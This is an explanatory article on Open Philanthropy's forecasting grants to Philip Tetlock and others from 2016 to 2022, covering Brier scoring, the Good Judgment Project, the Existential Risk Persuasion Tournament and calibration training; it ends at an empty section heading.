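# Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants before its forecasting program, 2016 to 2022

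## Open Philanthropy and the science of forecasting in early 2016

Between March 2016 and December 2022, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made fourteen publicly listed forecasting grants, worth about $23 million. The money funded research by Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania; websites such as Metaculus that collect and score people's predictions; and firms that sell forecasts. Forecasting was not then one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, the fields it had officially chosen to fund.

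In early 2016 Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The EA Forum's entry *Open Philanthropy* traces it to a partnership that began in late 2011 between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money. The partners called the venture GiveWell Labs at first and the Open Philanthropy Project from August 2014. It left GiveWell in 2017, dropped "Project" from its name around the end of 2019 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, was its executive director in 2016, and Luke Muehlhauser was a research analyst. Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that by October he was the main person responsible for improving forecasting there. Both men took part in a call on 8 March that Open Philanthropy wrote up as *A conversation with Philip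 Tetlock* (2016). Open Philanthropy made its first forecasting grant, to Tetlock, the same month.

### How forecasts are scored

Scoring a forecast requires a checkable event, a date and a probability. Even then, a single forecast reveals little about a forecaster's skill, because an event with a true chance of 70% fails to happen three times in ten. Scorers therefore assess many forecasts together, looking for two different skills.

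One skill is calibration. When a well-calibrated person says something has a 30% chance of happening, it happens about 30% of the time. Most people without training are overconfident. Muehlhauser gives the example of statements made with 90% confidence that prove true only 70% of the time. But someone given a list of statements, half of them true, can answer "50%" to every one and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which are true. The other skill is resolution, which means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not.

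The Brier score rewards both. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, sets out the version that Open Philanthropy applies to its own staff. For N forecasts, where p is the probability stated and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a perfectly wrong one scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Squaring also gives forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

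Suppose two forecasters predict the same ten events, five of which happen. Forecaster A says 50% each time and scores 0.25. Forecaster B says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. Eight of her forecasts miss by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04 each, and two miss by 0.8, a squared error of 0.64 each, so her average score is 0.16. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts have resolution.

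An identity that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) use in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* shows where B's advantage comes from:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate, here 50%. Variability is the overall rate times one minus that rate, so it depends only on the events. Forecaster C, added to the table, sorts the events as B does but says 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%.

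| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C: 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

C knows as much as B but loses almost half of the gain through overconfidence. Tetlock's research group uses an older form of the score that counts both outcomes of a yes-or-no question and so runs from 0 to 2. The group's scores are halved below to match the scale used here.

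### Tetlock's study of experts

Tetlock began asking experts for forecasts in 1984 and wound the work down by 2003. According to his summary, which Open Philanthropy quoted in *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, 284 people made 28,000 predictions. They included officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. Many did only slightly better than chance, and they usually did worse than simple extrapolation algorithms. Those with the largest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues.

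Tetlock gave every question a fixed set of answers that covered all the possibilities without overlapping, such as whether a state's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing would get that question right one time in three, and this rate is the "chance" level against which he measured the experts. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports results for forecasts one to two years out and for longer ones, mostly three to five years out. Accuracy declined towards chance on the longer forecasts, but when Muehlhauser checked the scores for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he found the drop smaller than he had assumed. People nonetheless often cite the book's results as proof that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years.

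The "dilettantes" who held their own against the specialists in *Expert Political Judgment* were also experts, forecasting outside their precise field. Arb Research, a consultancy, found this when it went back to the book after publishing *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review posted under the user names technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb. Undergraduates did far worse than either group, so the book does not show that amateurs can match experts, although many readers remember it that way. Collins, reviewing the book in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts forecast badly and others do worse.

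### The Good Judgment Project

From September 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In its first two years, it beat the official control group by 60% and then 78%, and the rival universities by 30% to 70%, according to the passage from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* that Open Philanthropy quoted. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the project's lead over a simple average of the crowd to training, teams and prediction markets, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and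 better algorithms for combining forecasts.

The project assigned its volunteers to different conditions at random, so its experiments can show, at least in part, which of these things worked. A funder could not learn this from the winning margin. The first season began with 2,246 volunteers. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and those who answered enough questions received a flat $150 regardless of accuracy.

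The training took about 45 minutes in the early seasons and never more than an hour. It taught people to start from a reference class (how often do events of this kind happen?), to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones across all four seasons. In the first season, they scored 0.19 instead of 0.21, where lower is better. The gain per forecast was small, but it was large for an hour of training. The article came out six months after the first Tetlock grant, but Tetlock had already told Open Philanthropy on the March call to expect about 10%. Chang and colleagues left out anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer in a year, so the figure applies only to people who kept forecasting. They could not tell which lesson mattered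 most. Forecasts were most accurate when forecasters reported using reference classes, though that is only a correlation.

Working in teams helped more. Mellers and colleagues compared three groups of volunteers: some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25 who exchanged news and arguments on a website. Each group was more accurate than the one before. Team members also received extra lessons in how to explain and criticize a forecast, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the lessons and the teamwork.

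For the second season, the project took the 60 best performers from the first, roughly the top 2%, named them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. Their lead over other forecasters grew, whereas they should have fallen back towards the average if luck had produced their early scores. The table gives second-season Brier scores for questions open at least a month, grouped by when people made the forecast.

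| Second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training added little for people already in teams, at least that year, when some of the "untrained" forecasters had taken a different course the year before. The superforecasters' lead was much larger and is harder to explain. Much of it came from better resolution, but they also worked harder, updating their forecasts on each question 7.8 times on average, against 1.6 for ordinary teams. To estimate the effect of grouping them together, the project compared them with forecasters in the top 3% to 5%, who had just missed the cut. The gap widened over the next two years, which is decent evidence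 that elite teams improve forecasting beyond the effect of selecting good forecasters, though it doesn't show whether the teammates, the title or the extra hours were responsible.

None of this made surprises predictable. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates over time. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone. Most of the project's forecasts also covered only the next one to six months.

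The Good Judgment Project was government-funded academic research that produced the tournament results and published them in journals. Good Judgment Inc. is a for-profit company that grew out of the project as the tournament ended. Tetlock and Mellers co-founded the company, and Terry Murray was its chief executive in March 2016. It sells forecasts and training, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that superforecasters are skilled. Its later customers included Open Philanthropy.

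### Did superforecasters beat the intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional analysts with access to classified intelligence by 30%. When Open Philanthropy announced the first grant, it repeated the claim but attributed the number to "one news article", a 2014 piece by Spiegel that had qualified it with "reportedly". An older source is *More Chatter Than Needed*, a David Ignatius column in The Washington Post of 1 November 2013. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters did "about 30 percent better than the average" for analysts who could see secret data.

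The study that people usually cite for the claim came later and made a different comparison, between the intelligence community's internal prediction market and the Good Judgment Project's most accurate way of combining forecasts. Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of the tournament, and colleagues used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Analysts traded on these questions in the internal market. The Good Judgment Project's algorithm, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 100%, beat the market by 34.7%.

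Its inputs came from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Arb's review at first described the winners as superforecasters, as several academic papers had. A commenter objected, and Arb corrected the text after Good Judgment Inc. confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Two of the company's staff, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then conceded that imprecise wording on its website had added to the confusion. They also noted that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published, so his figure probably rests on other data, which nobody has identified. The best evidence they could offer for superforecasters was indirect. In the following season, a market of superforecasters did about as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts' market the year before.

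Perhaps little of the 34.7% gap reflects better forecasters. Arb Research noted that the volunteers and the analysts did about equally well when Goldstein compared their markets, and that a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The volunteers did better only when a more sophisticated algorithm combined their forecasts, and nobody ran that algorithm on the analysts' forecasts. Goldstein's team had also picked it as the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it. Arb was 85% confident that the method of combining forecasts explains part of the gap. Pay and a tendency among analysts to trust information because it is secret may also have contributed, but no one has separated these effects.

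The analysts' market is an odd proxy for expertise in any case. Christian Ruhl, a co-author of a white paper on forecasting for governments, replied to Arb that analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. It is also unclear how the market compares with the written reports that analysts normally produce. Stastny and Lehner, in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), found the market significantly more accurate. Mandel, in *Too soon to tell* (2019), disputed that conclusion, which depended on five outside analysts inferring probabilities from the reports' prose.

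Arb found surprisingly few studies on the wider question of how generalists compare with specialists. It was 99% confident that practised forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. In the best study it found comparing forecasters with experts, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In the only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, which was then unpublished, the forecasters had an edge of about 3%. On the March 2016 call, Tetlock had told Karnofsky and Muehlhauser that in Good Judgment's workshops with other organizations, specialists in a field typically out-forecast generalists from outside it.

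## Grants for Philip Tetlock's research, 2016 to 2022

In December 2015, Tetlock posted on Twitter to gauge interest in an idea for scoring the predictions of famous commentators. Several people at Open Philanthropy already followed his research and contacted him to ask about his funding. Three months later, Open Philanthropy gave him $500,000. It described the award as a "one-off grant" outside its focus areas, since it was only beginning to consider the social sciences as a possible field.

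Open Philanthropy's staff let Tetlock spend the money on any of his forecasting work. He had not yet settled the details of his new projects, and they mainly wanted to give a researcher with a strong record some freedom to develop them. They had also considered paying for a pilot year of particular projects, a small planning meeting or a large conference to attract attention.

### The Alpha Pundit Challenge

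Tetlock had two projects in mind to make political debate less polarized. In the Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments, experts on opposite sides of a dispute, such as the one over the Affordable Care Act, would write questions about it and forecast the answers. The Alpha Pundit Challenge would turn well-known commentators' vague predictions into probabilities.

People on both sides of a policy debate usually rely on predictions, but they phrase them too loosely for anyone to check. Dick Cheney, for instance, said that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran "will lead to a nuclear-armed Iran", but he didn't say by when. Tetlock thought that if the public came to expect explicit forecasts, commentators would have to answer for their mistakes. He thought they would also have a reason to listen to their opponents, from whom they might learn something that improved their forecasts.

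Most commentators did not want to state numerical probabilities, so Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, proposed having others infer them. A politically balanced panel of readers would estimate the probability that a commentator had meant, and the project would publish the estimate and invite corrections. Superforecasters would then forecast the same event. Tetlock had already tried this on articles by Larry Summers, Paul Krugman, Tom Friedman and Peggy Noonan. Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had written that the risks "tilt heavily" toward inflation below official targets. The readers took this to mean a probability between 70% and 99%. The project used 85%, the middle of that range, while the superforecasters gave a probability of 72%.

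The panel's choice of 85% can decide who wins. If inflation did stay below target, Summers would beat the superforecasters, with a squared error of 0.02 to their 0.08. But if the panel had read his words as 70%, his error would be 0.09 and he would narrowly lose. Changing the reading from 85% to 70% would also change the winner if inflation did not stay below target. A commentator who lost could therefore blame the panel's reading, at least until the project had scored a great many predictions. Tetlock acknowledged that the project would need many and called it a "long-haul effort".

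Open Philanthropy's staff justified the grant by the criteria they used to choose between causes. They thought the work was important because it could affect many major decisions, and neglected because Tetlock seemed to have less money than he could use. They thought it was tractable because people had already learned from his research how to forecast better, and the research had attracted public attention. In the longer term, they would consider the grant a moderate success if the projects did for policy debate what Nate Silver's statistical models had done for the analysis of presidential elections.

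Open Philanthropy's staff also called the grant speculative. Tetlock had other commitments and expected to have little time for the projects, though he hoped to hire superforecasters for the daily work. The staff knew of nobody involved who had much experience running a large public project. Tetlock had raised $200,000 elsewhere and was talking to other funders, so Open Philanthropy's money might replace theirs. The staff judged that the grant would at least let him move faster and perhaps attempt something more ambitious.

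As part of an experiment in recording forecasts about its own grants, Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that the Alpha Pundit Challenge, or something like it, would convert at least five more pundit predictions into numbers by the end of 2016. This was a modest target, because Tetlock had converted claims by four commentators before he had the grant. At 50%, the staff seem to have been unsure whether the project would get going at all.

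It is unclear whether it did, because there seems to be no public record of the challenge after the grant. Open Philanthropy planned to talk to Tetlock about every six months and to publish an update after one or two years, or sooner if it made a follow-up grant. It funded him again sixteen months later, but its announcement did not discuss the 2016 projects. In July 2025, its web page for the first grant still had no update, no result for the forecast and no information on what had happened to the Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments. The staff may well have learned the answers from Tetlock, but outsiders cannot tell what the $500,000 grant produced.

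### Making Conversations Smarter, Faster

Open Philanthropy made its next grant for Tetlock's research in July 2017, giving the University of Pennsylvania $1.3 million, about three times as much as the previous grant. It added $250,000 in February 2019. According to *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock's "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster" Forecasting Project* (2017), the money was for early development and testing of a system for reasoning in groups. Tetlock and Mellers led the work with Daniel Kahneman, the Princeton psychologist known for his research on errors of judgment. Muehlhauser was the grant investigator.

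The system was to reward people for the quality of their contributions to a policy debate or forecasting exercise. The researchers also hoped to find "super analysts", people unusually good at distinguishing strong ideas, arguments and evidence from weak ones, much as the Good Judgment Project had found superforecasters.

In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, an economist who later worked with Tetlock, said the Good Judgment Project had not looked at the quality of its forecasters' explanations. He said explanations matter because an official will find it hard to act on a bare number from strangers recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who can explain what is driving events.

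But arguments are harder to score than forecasts, because there is no outcome to check them against. Open Philanthropy did not explain how the system would measure an argument's strength. It described the grant as groundwork for later studies that would test the system properly, but no paper or tool with the project's name seems to be public. The researchers may have used the money for work they published under other titles.

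### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Good Judgment Project had dealt mainly with the near future, but Open Philanthropy also cared about events decades away. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Tetlock's team $275,000 to plan a possible large tournament. The tournament would study how to get accurate forecasts about "distant and sometimes hard-to-define events" (Open Philanthropy, *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*).

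Eight months later, Tetlock's team opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had participants forecast threats to humanity as far ahead as 2100. The team already had money for such a tournament before the planning grant. In *July 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants*, Bergal (2021) reported a grant to Karger, Tetlock and Pavel Atanasov to run a tournament on existential risk. The fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects, paid $200,000 of the $572,000 cost, and another donor paid the rest. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy but was writing for the fund. Schukraft (2023), announcing a prize on Open Philanthropy's behalf, wrote that Open Philanthropy had provided no funding specifically for the tournament. The planning may still have helped, but Open Philanthropy has not claimed that it did.

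The tournament had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. They answered 59 questions, many of them for several dates. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organizers brought superforecasters and experts together to argue. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

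A forecaster in 2022 can't be rewarded that year for being right about 2100, and nobody would be alive to receive a reward for correctly forecasting extinction. The organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, a method explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. In the tournament, people who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations earned bonuses. The method rests on the hope that people who understand others' judgments also forecast well. However, if a whole group shares a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting it.

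The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the median forecasts. The organizers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from different views of how fragile the world is in general. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk.

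Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. This is some evidence against the theory behind the 2016 grant, that explicit forecasts would give opponents a reason to learn from each other. The tournament did not fully test that theory. Tetlock also wanted commentators to fear for their public reputations, but participants mostly knew each other by anonymous usernames, and the answers to the largest questions will not be known for decades.

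Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then. Another had wanted to set up calls because they found the subjects too complicated for written threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A later project suggests that better conversation would not have closed the gap. It resembled the Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments that Tetlock had proposed in 2016, though nothing shows that the 2016 grant led to it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the project brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their views barely converged.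 They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the most informative one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The tournament's figures need careful handling, partly because the experts were not a typical sample of their fields. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, as had 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought this effect would be weaker among the experts and superforecasters, but the team had not tested that. Karger said that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts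 of very unlikely events, which was the problem behind the planning grant.

He nonetheless saw value in writing the forecasts down. People who argue about policy on AI or pandemics already assume some level of risk, usually without stating it, and published forecasts give them specific numbers to dispute. He compared the forecasts to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked inflation expectations since the 1960s. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* went further, treating the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating future risks of biological catastrophe.

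In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy made two grants to the Forecasting Research Institute, a new organization that Tetlock had co-founded. He became its chief scientist and Karger its research director. The grants totaled $6,305,675 over three years, more than twice the total of Open Philanthropy's three earlier grants for Tetlock's work. They paid for a new forecasting platform and for research comparing forecasting methods. Open Philanthropy described them as following on from the 2021 planning grant, which connects the planning more clearly to the institute than to the tournament. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy also gave the institute a $75,000 prize for its report on the tournament. Schukraft explained that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants.

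### How the forecasts about AI turned out

By mid-2025, the organizers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, which seems to count each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. AI had advanced much faster than most participants expected, and the superforecasters had been the more sceptical group. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to what later happened.

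| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' more accurate predictions on AI therefore do not show that they were better forecasters. Perhaps they expected technology of every kind to move faster, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

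Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant was no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Experts in Tetlock's research decades earlier had also been less accurate than simple extrapolation. These simple rules suited many of the questions because the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the current trend.

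The organizers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-term risk to trust, but so far the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 have all been close to zero. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

Newer forecasts about AI have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including some from a panel that the institute runs. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic about AI progress than most of its members, but his own forecast was also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very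 hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. These forecasters could already see how fast AI had moved since 2022, so surprise at the first chatbots cannot explain their errors. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

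The institute's chief executive admits being underwhelmed by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predict AI's abilities, but also credits the 2022 tournament with partly inspiring Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. Participants had expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, though they underestimated how soon. Progress on those benchmarks also had little bearing on their disagreements about AI's effects on the world, so there was a case for funding new ones. The chief executive has an interest in claiming this influence, but Open Philanthropy did cite the tournament when it published the call.

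## Why Karnofsky and Muehlhauser wanted forecasts, and how accurate their staff were

Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Helen Toner, another research analyst, used the call with Tetlock on 8 March 2016 mainly to find out how Open Philanthropy's staff could get better at forecasting. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, they were already thinking of hiring a developer to build calibration software. Users would answer questions, state how confident they were and find out whether their confidence was justified. Tetlock thought this could be valuable.

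Many of Open Philanthropy's grants depend on events years away, and people learn little from forecasts that take twenty years to check. Tetlock suggested "Bayesian question clusters", sets of near-term events that one would expect to see if the world were heading towards the distant outcome. For example, if AI were advancing fast enough to disrupt labor markets, driverless Ubers might appear by the end of 2017. Staff could score the near-term forecasts and use the results to revise the distant one. If driverless Ubers were twice as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, seeing them should double the odds of fast progress.

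Tetlock thought methods for combining a team's judgments were especially useful, because averaging several estimates cancels some of their errors. He described the Delphi method, in which team members anonymously submit a probability and their reasons, discuss everyone's answers and then forecast again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with the boss, and Tetlock put the gain in accuracy at about 10%. He also suggested paying an outside forecaster to answer the same questions as the staff. If Open Philanthropy's specialists could not beat a smart generalist in their own fields, they would have plenty of room to improve.

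### Risky grants and a forecast about AI

Karnofsky's approach to grantmaking depended heavily on probabilities. In April, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. His example on Open Philanthropy's website compared two $1 million grants with equal expected value. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths, while the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing.

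The comparison depends on the 10% estimate. If the true chance were 5%, the risky grant would be worth half as much as the safe one, and its funder might see many such grants fail before noticing the mistake. Karnofsky accepted that precise estimates were often impossible and that a funder of unpopular ideas would sometimes look overconfident, but he thought that actually being overconfident would do great harm.

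In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in May, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. The forecast helped justify making the risks of advanced AI a major priority.

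Karnofsky had little hard evidence for his figure. Surveys of AI researchers gave a similar one, but he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers who were friends of his, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI, and the list did not look especially long. He wrote that events like this seemed nearly impossible to forecast, and that studying Tetlock's work was one way Open Philanthropy was trying to do better.

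Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast with a date of 2036. It will still be hard to score then, because "at least 10%" is a lower bound and Karnofsky admitted that his definition left plenty of room for judgment.

### Muehlhauser's case for training

In October 2016, Muehlhauser explained why Open Philanthropy was working on forecasting. Grantmakers rely on subjective judgments about the quality of evidence, the abilities of grantees and what would happen without the grant. Open Philanthropy often stated these judgments as probabilities, such as a 20% chance that a criminal justice campaign would succeed. Muehlhauser thought people could learn to make such judgments more accurately, and that grantmakers should therefore try. He was surprised that so few organizations did.

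His main evidence concerned calibration training. Someone who discovers that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure can start saying 65% instead, and they can practise on hundreds of questions in a few hours. Hubbard Decision Research, a company that sells the training, reported some of the most striking results. Its founder, Doug Hubbard, said that 80% of the more than 1,000 people it had trained reached perfect calibration on trivia questions within hours. He also claimed that the training predicts success at real forecasting, citing his own data and at least one controlled trial, which was not randomized.

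Muehlhauser had attended one of the company's webinars. The two other participants were grossly overconfident at first but perfectly calibrated on the final set of questions, which he found "somewhat inspiring to watch".

The evidence from elsewhere was less dramatic. A 2004 review by Rieber summarized several studies that found short-term and long-term improvements. Royal Dutch Shell trained its geologists on old cases from its archives, asking them for the probability of finding oil before revealing the result, and the geologists reportedly became well calibrated. They practised the kind of judgment they made at work, whereas trivia players do not, and Muehlhauser had less evidence that skill at trivia carries over to predicting, for example, whether a charity will hire a director on time.

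He listed other advice with some support in the research, although he had only skimmed many of the studies:

- train people in probabilistic reasoning, as the Good Judgment Project did;
- reward accuracy with money or the approval of peers;
- consider alternative explanations;
- break a problem into parts that are easier to estimate;
- combine several people's judgments;
- look for the traits of good forecasters, such as open-mindedness and a distrust of grand theories;
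- use prediction markets, which he had not yet studied;
- learn a lot about the subject.

He also passed on a common hypothesis that calibration training mainly improves calibration, while knowledge of the subject improves resolution.

His claim that few organizations try to improve their judgment was an impression, and he said good evidence was hard to find. He was thinking of people who have to rely on judgment alone, not banks or sports teams with large datasets and statistical models. Open Philanthropy's own efforts were modest. Staff had begun attaching probabilities to their grants, as with the 50% forecast on Tetlock's first grant, but had made little effort to make sure anyone could check them later. Some also entered public forecasting tournaments and prediction markets.

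Muehlhauser (2018), in *Reflections on the Development of "Calibrate Your Judgment"*, wrote that Open Philanthropy hired Spark Wave, a company led by Spencer Greenberg, in mid-2016 to develop the calibration software and released the app to the public in December 2018. The app is free, contains thousands of questions and, according to Muir (2019), charts users' accuracy over time. Open Philanthropy expected many users to find it the most useful free training of its kind, but thought a developer with a much larger budget could make something more engaging.

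Four months before the release, Greenberg's *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) proposed ways to score answers in such a program, so the app probably uses these rules or similar ones. The "Practical" rules apply when an answer is either right or wrong. The "Distance" and "Order of magnitude" rules apply when the user gives a range meant to contain the true number. Greenberg based the rules partly on user testing, because people learn little from scores that confuse them.

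### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Karnofsky could not learn from calibration training whether a forecast about 2036 was worth making. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to answer that question by studying old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found it difficult to learn much from them, for seven reasons.

Many forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a "central data storage facility" with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet might count, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or millions. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual figure, but their numbers differed substantially and one counted only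 people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so their calibration was unknown. Without simple baseline forecasts of the same events, nobody could tell how hard the questions had been. Forecasters often had little reason to aim for accuracy, because no one planned to check their forecasts. When one method did better than another, researchers had seldom run an experiment that could show why. Finally, the old exercises might not resemble a grantmaker's forecasts closely enough to be useful.

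Muehlhauser tried to get better data by commissioning a new study from researchers who had already scored a large collection of technology forecasts. Mullins registered the plan in advance and completed the study in 2018, but it had several of the same problems. Muehlhauser did not find its comparison with random guessing convincing.

Tetlock's early research on experts avoided most of these problems, and some of its questions were about events 10 or 25 years away. Few of those periods had ended when he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, but most would end by 2022. In March 2023, Muehlhauser updated his article to note that Tetlock and colleagues had published further evidence from these long-range forecasts.

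Even a good result for Tetlock's experts would be hard to apply to Open Philanthropy's staff. Grant investigators wrote their questions quickly and often imprecisely, without the great care Tetlock had taken over his. But many of the staff had done hours of calibration training, which few if any of Tetlock's experts had. Muehlhauser concluded that Open Philanthropy should keep making long-range forecasts and eventually learn from its own record.

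### Karnofsky's later case for probabilities

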